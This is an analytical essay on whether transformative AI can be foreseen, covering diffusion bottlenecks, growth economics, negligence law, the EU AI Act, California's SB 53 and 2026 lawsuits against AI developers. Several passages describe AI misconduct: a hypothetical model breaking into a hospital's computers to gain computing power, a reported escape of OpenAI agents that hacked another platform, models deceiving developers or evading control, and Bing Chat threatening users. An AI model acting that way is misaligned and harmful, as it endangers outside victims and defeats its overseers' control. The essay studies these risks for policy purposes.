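The gap between a method and a useful product can be large. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

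The last stage usually takes longest. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine (cited in IMF, 2025). At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to matter much. If an industry accounts for 2 percent of output and doubles its productivity, total output rises by only about 2 percent. To get the full benefit, firms also had to move workers into factories, and later rebuild production lines around electricity. Some organizations never make such changes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

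Slow stages also slow down the fast ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to see each version drive safely on real roads before letting the next one do more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important work to be more like driving than chess.

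If they are right, the answer to Lazar's second question is clearly yes. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. But they don't think this makes AI's effects foreseeable. They say that even if AI's capabilities stop improving, its social impact three to five years ahead is "anyone's guess". They note that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widespread AI election manipulation that many people predicted did not happen.

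This is a serious problem for Lazar, who thinks that answering yes to both his questions vindicates anticipatory ethics for TAI. He could reply that he only wants to identify hazards, and that a hazard can be real even if the harm doesn't occur. This reply works for the elections but not for the companions, a hazard most people failed to list. So a stable society is necessary for good projections in his sense, but it doesn't guarantee them.

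Lazar thinks it is "not remotely plausible" to call AI an intrinsically normal technology, but he agrees that social and human factors will help determine its impact. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who shares their account of how technology affects society accepts their thesis, so by their standard Lazar at least partly accepts it.

### The exception for a discontinuity

In a 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor applied their argument even to AI that improves itself. They argued that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in hospitals, courts and customers, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. In a note to the guide, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

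By July 2026, the concession was part of the main argument. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Four months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A doubling in speed isn't obviously a discontinuity, and Narayanan's exception would be easier to test if he had said how large an acceleration would count as one.

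In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organizations will determine the pace of change. They also criticize those who treat existing institutions as fixed. They see institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform to keep working. If governments take this advice, society will look less like it does now when TAI arrives, though for better reasons than the decline Lazar fears.

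### The case for fast change

Lazar expects AI to spread faster than most earlier technologies because companies that build or finance it already own much of the software everyone else uses. Larry Page and Sergey Brin's research on ranking web pages took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, a new method for predicting which advertisements people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of a conference talk. Companies can now give a new model to billions of people with a software update. Lazar expects very powerful AI to arrive overnight in some fields and slowly in others.

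Narayanan and Kapoor respond by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. An update gives people access to a model, but it doesn't make them use it or reorganize their work around it. Almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. OpenAI then began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. This supports both sides a little, because people were slow to change their habits, but the company was able to increase use without waiting for them to do so.

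The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look instead at the most cautious ones. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type the case into a chatbot without asking for permission.

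The two sides disagree about how many doctors were using chatbots for clinical work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Both figures are old, and the questions were probably different. But if experts disagree this much about the present, it is hard to be very confident in either side's forecast of how AI will spread.

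The AI Futures Project also thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than the average firm. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. On this view, society could change very fast even if most of the economy adopted AI slowly, because the fast adopters would hold so much power.

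Economists have a separate argument for rapid change. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth, and in less than three years at 30 percent.

The main argument is that AI could let an economy reinvest its output in labor as well as machines. Today, people can spend this year's output on more machines, but they can't produce more adult workers by next year. Extra machines are of limited use without workers, so growth stays modest. If AI can do the workers' jobs, people can buy more of both, and doubling both should roughly double output. Some of the new AI workers would also do research that makes all the others more productive, so output would more than double, leaving even more to reinvest.

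Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth from AI, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that such growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Their conclusion also depends on AI being able to replace human labor very broadly. Lazar cites them for the claim that even "relatively prosaic AI" could put the world on a path to such growth, but their argument doesn't support a claim that strong. If AI replaced office workers but not builders or miners, the economy would still need a good deal of human labor, and nobody could buy more of it.

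### The economy so far

AI's effects so far have been far from transformative, and it has not greatly changed national output or employment. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan stresses that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, with an estimated gain in labor productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percent. According to figures Todd collected, people still did only 5.7 percent of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 was less than a thousandth of world output.

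Simple arithmetic suggests why. In the 2024 estimates, the productivity gain is always a quarter of the share of hours worked with AI, so an hour with AI produces about 25 percent more than an hour without it. If the same ratio applied to the 5.7 percent of tasks, productivity would be about 1.4 percent higher than without AI. Over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

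At that ratio, using AI for every hour of work would raise output once, by only 25 percent. That would be a very good result for an economic policy, but far from an industrial revolution. For AI to transform the economy, each hour of use must add much more output, which probably means AI doing whole jobs or making discoveries instead of helping people with their existing tasks. Better models have presumably raised the ratio since 2024. A rise in the ratio would be better evidence that TAI is approaching than a rise in the number of users.

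### How much a bottleneck matters

Suppose AI makes a share *f* of a process *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. The same formula explained why researchers who work much faster with AI may finish their projects only somewhat sooner. Applied to the rest of society, it gives these results:

| Share AI speeds up | That share is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
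|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up 90 percent of the work, the whole can become at most ten times as fast, however intelligent the AI is. Making that 90 percent instant instead of a hundred times faster adds little. Raising the share from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit from 10 to 100 times. Past a certain level of AI capability, then, a forecaster learns more by studying which work AI doesn't speed up than by studying how capable it is.

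Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. For a tenfold speed-up, the steps that AI can't accelerate must take up no more than a tenth of the total time now. Kapoor and colleagues cite such predictions as an example of technological determinism and mention the usual objection, that clinical trials take years however quickly an AI finds new drugs. If a drug needs three years of discovery and seven of trials, instant discovery makes the whole process only 1.4 times as fast.

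Amodei had considered this objection. He argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs don't work very well, so researchers need many patients to tell whether they work. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Trials of better drugs would therefore be shorter. This is a good point about recruiting patients, but better drugs wouldn't much shorten the wait for side effects that take ten years to appear.

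The formula also describes only how long one project takes, although many can run at once. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, hospitals with enough patients, doctors and money could in principle test them all in the same seven years. After that initial wait, ten times as many treatments would become available. But where each discovery builds on the results of the last, progress would still have to wait for every trial in turn.

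The share *f* rises when AI learns to do more of the remaining steps, as it would if robots became skilled enough to run most laboratory experiments. It also rises when people remove a slow step or replace it with a faster one. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, what prevents researchers from doing more drug testing by computer simulation, and how regulators could change their procedures. A new company can sometimes raise *f* more easily than an old one, because it can design its work around AI from the start instead of reorganizing existing departments.

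But *f* can also be smaller than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the slow parts are slow because of rules or other outside constraints. Productivity gains can also offset each other. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many arguments, the lawyers are more productive, but the case doesn't end any sooner.

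Narayanan and the AI Futures Project disagree largely about whether AI would raise *f* by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external and should be, so they are partly recommending that people keep them. The AI Futures Project expects competition, and eventually the AIs' own influence, to weaken those limits. Nobody can settle the question by studying AI alone, because the answer depends on what governments and companies decide to allow.

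Bottlenecks also protect people unevenly. A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug it developed with AI, but a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without anyone's approval. Lazar's slides make the general point that rigid institutions will block many of AI's benefits without slowing the most serious risks. So even if AI diffuses slowly on average, some harms could spread as fast as the software does.

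### Direction and speed

The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, suggests a way to find common ground. The people he affectionately calls crazy believe that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost at once. Each belief combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams is sceptical of the view as a whole, but he thinks the best arguments against it show, at most, that its supporters are wrong about speed and scale.

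The bottleneck formula fits his description. Its result is greater than 1 whenever *s* is greater than 1 and *f* is greater than 0. A bottleneck can therefore make AI's effect disappointingly small, but it can't by itself make work slower than before. This argument is a reason to expect TAI later rather than never.

The direction of AI's capabilities is much clearer than that of its effects on society. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the technology but say that the predictions about social effects were, overall, "not directionally correct", and Kokotajlo conceded this point about social effects. Similarly, one can be confident that AI will get better at finding flaws in software without knowing whether this will help attackers more than defenders.

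Speed can also change the kind of effect AI has, even when the direction is the same. Suppose people in some occupation work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, so that 2.5 percent of the original staff retire each year. If AI halves the need for them over twenty years, employers can stop hiring and retirements will halve the staff. If it halves the need in two years, only 5 percent will have retired and employers will dismiss another 45 percent. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the occupation would shrink by half would still not know whether to expect a gradual decline or mass unemployment.

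### What one can project

Pressure on a particular institution is often fairly easy to project. It is usually enough to know that AI makes a task easy and that the institution relied on the task being hard. Many public offices, for instance, can deal with complaints only because writing a good one takes an evening and most people don't bother. Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints a month and can handle 1,500. If AI triples the number it receives, the backlog grows by 1,500 a month and reaches 18,000 after a year. This projection doesn't require a date for TAI or a theory of superintelligence.

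AI could also reduce tax revenue. A government that raises half its revenue from wages would lose a quarter of its revenue if AI halved total wages, unless it taxed something else. TAI may put deeper pressure on democratic government. Lazar points out that existing political theories assume people are roughly equal, vulnerable to one another and dependent on one another. A government that needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers has a practical reason to listen to them. TAI could weaken that reason in any country where machines did most of the work and fighting.

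People's responses are much harder to project. The overwhelmed office could charge a fee, use AI to read the complaints or restrict who may complain, and each choice would produce a different institution. If ten institutions each have three plausible responses, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. The responses also affect one another. For example, a new tax on computing power would change what the office could afford to automate.

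We therefore mostly can't foresee the settled order that eventually emerges, even if today's society is stable enough to make a good starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower change, make much the same point. At the start of the industrial revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Someone who visited a Lancashire cotton mill in 1790 could have seen that hand spinners would lose their living and that parishes would have to support more of the poor, but could hardly have predicted factory inspectors, mass trade unions, compulsory schooling and old-age pensions.

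## What risks does the law already treat as foreseeable?

The visitor to the cotton mill could foresee one kind of harm without foreseeing industrial society. Courts have long dealt with such partial foresight, because many legal duties depend on whether someone could reasonably have anticipated a harm. AI laws in Europe and California use the same idea, so some developers already have duties that depend on what they can foresee.

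### The test in negligence law

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by being careless. In the English-speaking countries where it developed, a court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated, and what that person would have done about it. A company that never considered the risk of fire can still be liable if a competent company in the same business would have considered it.

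The person suing has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, an English court ruled against a worker after a cover slipped into a bath of extremely hot liquid and an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over him. The court held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not.

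Both victims suffered burns, so the result depended largely on how broadly the judges described the harm. Lawyers could have the same argument about AI, since "an attack on somebody's computers" is easy to foresee, but "an attack by an agent that an earlier agent designed" is less so.

A harm can also be foreseeable without being likely. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if

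*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a loss would be $1 billion, and one expert puts its probability at 10 percent and another at 60. A precaution that would prevent it for $50 million is reasonable on either estimate. One that costs $300 million is reasonable only on the second. A court can therefore sometimes decide what care was due without deciding which forecaster was right.

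### The European clauses

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is harmed, whereas negligence cases usually begin afterwards. Article 9, as adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this to include misuse that may result from foreseeable interaction with other AI systems, which will matter more as AI agents deal with one another more often.

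Article 3 contains a clause that matters more for TAI. It defines the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public safety or "society as a whole", among other things. The word "or" means that effects can count before they occur. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks, and the Act's preamble already mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

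In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but it did not change the definition of systemic risk. It also allows the European Commission to limit Article 9 duties for products that other EU safety laws already cover equally well. According to the law firm CMS, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm DWT, gives the starting date for California's law.

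| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU: assess and reduce systemic risks of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| California: SB 53 | January 1, 2026 |
| EU: Article 9, for standalone uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| EU: Article 9, for AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

### California's thresholds

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is more specific about the harm. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

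- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

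The words "single incident" exclude much of what people worry about with TAI. If AI slowly left half the workforce unemployed, or gave a few companies control over most of the economy, neither would be a catastrophe under SB 53. The European definition is vaguer and might cover both.

"Foreseeable" is also a fairly low standard. *California's SB 53*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, contrasts it with a version of New York's RAISE Act, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Someone who gave a disaster a 5 percent chance could call it foreseeable but not probable.

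California legislators had earlier tried to regulate further ahead with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. A California Assembly analysis described the bill as targeting harm from models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". The bill shows that legislators can write a duty for a model nobody has built if they can name the harm.

### A developer's warning

Suppose a developer announces that its next model could automate AI research. A year later, while running experiments inside the company, the model breaks into a hospital's computers to get more computing power. Doctors lose access to medical records, and several patients suffer serious injuries and sue for negligence.

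The announcement would help the patients only partly. It shows that the developer had thought about a capability, but the patients have to show that the harm was of a foreseeable kind, and a model can automate research without breaking into anything. Earlier break-ins would be better evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. After an incident like that, any competent developer should expect that an agent might attack outside computers, whether or not the developer has published a warning.

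The patients would also have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions and that this caused their injuries. If the developer had kept the model off the internet and monitored it closely, the announcement would look like part of a careful approach. If it had done nothing, the announcement would count against it, because it could hardly claim that the model's abilities surprised it.

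Other victims would have a weaker case. If the model's discoveries spread to other companies and led to mass layoffs, the announcement would make the layoffs easier to foresee. But courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses to people who had no dealings with the defendant, so the workers would probably lose their case anyway.

Even if the developer said nothing, as a cautious lawyer might still advise, the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have anticipated. Silence would remove one piece of evidence, but rivals' warnings, published research and past incidents would help answer that question. The patients could also demand internal documents, and an executive who discussed the danger in emails but kept it from the public would look worse than one who had announced it. Silence could also be the basis of a claim. Explore New Jersey's *Former New Jersey Attorney General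 Matt Platkin Takes OpenAI to Court* describes an argument, from a separate case against OpenAI, that companies should be liable for failing to warn of hazards they know about.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish but have to keep the redacted information for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

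SB 53 doesn't list automating AI research as dangerous conduct, so a developer that saw no link between it and the listed conduct might not have to mention it under these duties. Silence is still generally a poor strategy for a developer that has already studied the danger. But a company that wanted to leave as little evidence as possible would avoid studying it at all, which is a good reason for the law to require assessments as well as publication.

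### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. As Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law, not on negligence, and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

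- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also cites a document that Anthropic filed with the securities regulator two days earlier to prepare for selling shares to the public, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. A company that wants to sell shares has to tell investors about serious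 risks, so this is another warning that it couldn't easily have withheld.

The warnings make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. But "really, really badly" doesn't identify a kind of harm, and Amodei's estimate isn't tied to a particular practice that would cause it. The allegations about hacking seem stronger, because unauthorized access to computers is a familiar legal wrong and the plaintiffs can point to particular incidents. The attempt to ban work on superintelligence is more ambitious, since the judge would have to stop a whole line of research over harm that hasn't happened yet.

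By November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims. Similar requests are pending elsewhere. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight states sued OpenAI, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. Bot Mutiny notes that another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

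### The legal test and Lazar's horizon

Like Lazar's conditional projections, the legal test concerns kinds of harm and doesn't require a date for TAI. The hospital's patients would not have to show that anyone could have predicted when AI would automate research or understood what the world would be like afterwards.

A harm can therefore be foreseeable in law even if TAI as a whole lies beyond Lazar's horizon, such as an agent breaking into computers to get what it needs. By contrast, Lazar worries that platform companies will use agents to gain more power. That harm is well inside the horizon, but it would be hard to sue over because courts don't usually recognize a gradual loss of influence to a large company as an injury.

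The two also differ in timing, since Lazar looks ahead while a judge in a negligence case usually assesses foreseeability after the harm has happened. People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it. Courts may therefore find harms foreseeable that developers could not have identified at the time. This would be unfair to developers but may make them more careful.

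### Harms unlike the known ones

One objection to clauses like these is that they cover only harms that resemble familiar ones. People call a harm foreseeable when they have seen something similar or can easily describe it, and SB 53 lists dangers that researchers had discussed for years. TAI could cause harm that nobody has thought of. In *Doughty v Turner*, for example, the worker got no damages because the reaction in the bath was new to everyone.

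The usual reply is that regular reassessment can widen what counts as foreseeable. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process that requires providers to use data gathered after a system goes on sale to look for risks they missed. Similarly, after *Doughty*, any factory using the same materials would have had to guard against an eruption.

The EU keeps the AI Act's list of banned practices under review, and in 2026 it added AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers makers who never intended this use, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. But the EU acted only after these systems were widely used. The word "reproducible" also fits harms that an inspector can produce on demand, and most of the dangers people associate with TAI can't be produced that way.

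California's review is narrower. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Those definitions determine who has to follow the law, not which harms it covers, so adding another kind of catastrophe would most likely take a new statute.

Reassessment also depends on somebody doing the work. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy in 2024 and found broad agreement that whether AI rules stay useful depends more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical detail. The delay to Article 9 supports this. Its standalone duties will start 16 months late, and if AI's task time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon will grow sixteenfold during the delay.

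SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. But loss of control by itself counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a developer's agents escaped and broke into another company without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, and even a diligent regulator could miss an excellent warning of worse escapes.

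## How does the answer change the case for acting early?

European and Californian lawmakers wrote rules for advanced AI without first settling whether anyone can foresee TAI. A government thinking of going further might conclude that TAI is foreseeable, that it isn't, or that nobody can tell yet, and each conclusion favors different measures.

### If TAI is foreseeable

Lazar thinks that if TAI lies within the horizon, people can start writing the equivalent of standard operating procedures for it. Hospitals have such procedures for a train crash. Nobody knows which train will crash or how many people it will injure, so the staff adapt the plan on the day, but they already know who is in charge and where to find extra beds.

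Lazar sets a fairly demanding test for these procedures. They must still be useful once TAI exists, not just rough ideas that people discard as they learn more. A schedule of tax rates for AI companies in 2035 would probably fail this test, but a plan for responding when an AI agent escapes its developer's control would probably pass. The plan could name the official who may order a data center to disconnect and the companies that the developer must warn, and neither depends much on how the agent works.

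He describes three ways of working on TAI, from the most cautious to the most ambitious:

- **Criticizing developers' own visions.** Besides asking how the public would control a company's safe superintelligence, critics can ask what relying on it would do to people. Lazar argues that citizens who let it solve their problems might eventually lose the ability to solve them.
- **Finding the assumptions that TAI would break.** "One person, one vote" assumes that a person can't make a thousand copies of herself the week before an election. An AI agent that counted as a person could do so. Lazar wants a list of such failures, as a specification for the theories that philosophers will have to write once they know more about the real systems.
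- **Modelling the transition.** The theorist works out the steps from existing institutions to new ones, and perhaps builds a political theory for the result.

Lazar offers these methods to people who already think TAI is within the horizon, but the methods require very different amounts of foresight. Criticizing a company's vision requires hardly any, since the company supplies the vision. Finding broken assumptions requires only a rough idea of what TAI could do. Modelling the transition requires answering yes to both of Lazar's questions, about the systems and about society. Someone who answered no to both could therefore still do much of the work.

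Being able to foresee TAI mainly strengthens the case for specific measures. If TAI will resemble current agents, governments can fund research on the faults those agents already have, require particular safeguards, and write rules for the market in agents before a few platforms control it. Foresight weakens the case for halting AI research in general, because people who can identify a hazard can usually deal with it more directly.

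### If it is not foreseeable

Lazar concludes that if the answers to his questions are no, anticipatory ethics for TAI is "neither feasible nor urgent". He is mostly right about feasibility, which depends on what people can know. But the claim about urgency doesn't follow, because urgency depends on how soon the harm could come and how bad it would be. An unknown disease spreading quickly through a city is urgent even if doctors don't know how to treat it.

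Lazar could defend the claim with his own argument about architecture. He thinks that if TAI arrives within a decade, it will probably resemble current systems. This seems to imply that unfamiliar TAI is probably more than a decade away, so there is no hurry.

But a claim that is only probable can't safely be turned around like this. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that TAI arrives within a decade, and an 80 percent chance that it will be familiar if it does. If it takes longer, suppose the chance that it will be familiar is 50 percent. Unfamiliar TAI within a decade then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent, and unfamiliar TAI later has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. If you became convinced that TAI would be unfamiliar, the chance of its arriving within a decade would be

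12 / (12 + 20) = 37.5 percent.

That is lower than 60 percent but still high enough to be urgent.

Perhaps Lazar means only that nobody should hurry to start a project that can't succeed. That is true, but other responses to the same danger could be possible and very urgent.

If transformative AI can't be foreseen today, there is more reason to adopt measures that help with many kinds of trouble, such as money in reserve, technical staff whom a government can reassign, and power grids that people can run by hand. There is less reason to write detailed technical standards, which probably wouldn't fit the systems that get built. If unfamiliar systems could arrive soon, the case for slowing AI development is also stronger, because a delay gives people time to find out what they are dealing with. If such systems are decades away, there is much less reason to delay.

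### A worked decision

How likely TAI is and how well people can foresee it are separate inputs to a decision. To see how each matters, suppose a ministry can either prepare for TAI now or wait for a warning. Let

- *p* be the chance that TAI arrives in the period the ministry is planning for,
- *q* the chance that, if TAI arrives, the warning comes too late,
- *u* the chance that early preparation fits the TAI that arrives,
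- *D* the damage that suitable preparation would avoid, and
- *C* the cost of preparing.

We assume that preparation after a timely warning always fits what is coming, because the ministry can see it by then. We also assume that a ministry that waits will spend *C* if TAI arrives, even if the spending comes too late to help.

A ministry that acts now pays *C* whatever happens, and suffers the damage if TAI arrives and the preparation doesn't fit. Its expected cost is

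*C* + *p*(1 − *u*)*D*.

A ministry that waits pays *C* only if TAI arrives, and suffers the damage if the warning is late. Its expected cost is

*p*(*C* + *qD*).

Acting now is therefore better if

*pD*(*q* + *u* − 1) > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.6, *D* = 100 and *C* = 5, the right-hand side is 3.5. If early preparation has a 70 percent chance of fitting, the left-hand side is 9 and the ministry should act. If the chance is 45 percent, the left-hand side is 1.5 and it should wait. The decision changes at about 52 percent.

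TAI is equally likely in both cases, so two officials who agree about timelines can still disagree about whether to prepare. Officials with different timelines can also both decide to prepare, because when *u* is 0.7, acting now is better for any *p* above one in seven. If the ministry treated an intelligence explosion before 2029 as TAI, it would make the same decision with Erdil's 20 percent as with Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50 percent.

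The example also shows that high stakes alone do not justify acting early. If *q* + *u* is less than 1, the left-hand side is negative however large *D* is. If *u* is 0.35, for instance, early preparation fails 65 percent of the time and waiting fails 60 percent of the time, so the ministry should wait even if preparing costs nothing. Sarma and colleagues caution that people can justify almost any precaution by arguing that being underprepared is worse than being overprepared. They add that the harm from overpreparing is easy to overlook, because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

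But the ministry can also prepare now and revise its preparations if a timely warning shows that they don't fit. Suppose a revision costs another 5, and that the chance of a late warning doesn't depend on whether the preparations fit. The ministry then suffers the damage only if its preparations don't fit and the warning is late.

| Expected cost | *u* = 0.7 | *u* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 19.5 | 19.5 |
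| Prepare now, never revise | 14.0 | 21.5 |
| Prepare now, revise if needed | 10.6 | 15.2 |

If the ministry can revise, preparing now is the better choice in both columns as long as *u* is at least about 22 percent. Revision also saves more when foresight is poor.

This assumes that the ministry can revise quickly and easily. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, predicts that it will be hard to amend, and warns that it could commit institutions to rules that don't suit the AI that eventually arrives. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but mostly to postpone duties. Laws with fixed review dates, and budgets that officials can redirect, come closer to the bottom row of the table.

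Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this whole exercise. They argue that probabilities of AI disasters have no sound basis, for much the same reasons that Knight gave for separating uncertainty from risk, and that even the direction of a policy's effect can be uncertain. This is a good reason not to set a budget by putting guesses into a formula. But a ministry that refuses to guess still has to act or wait, and it can at least use the formula to see which of its disagreements would change the decision.

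### If nobody can tell: waiting for evidence

When the answer is unsettled, the ministry doesn't know whether *u* is nearer to 0.7 or 0.45, and the obvious response is to find out more before committing to anything expensive. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They were writing during the dispute over California's SB 1047 and worried that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators didn't understand the risks.

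In the meantime, they wanted more transparency from developers, a system of early warnings, and research on how much AI adds to each danger compared with existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with suitable responses. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help create a pandemic could still agree on what to do if tests showed that it could.

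Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased and waiting won't correct it. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. And a record of safe operation is weak evidence against a failure that has never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

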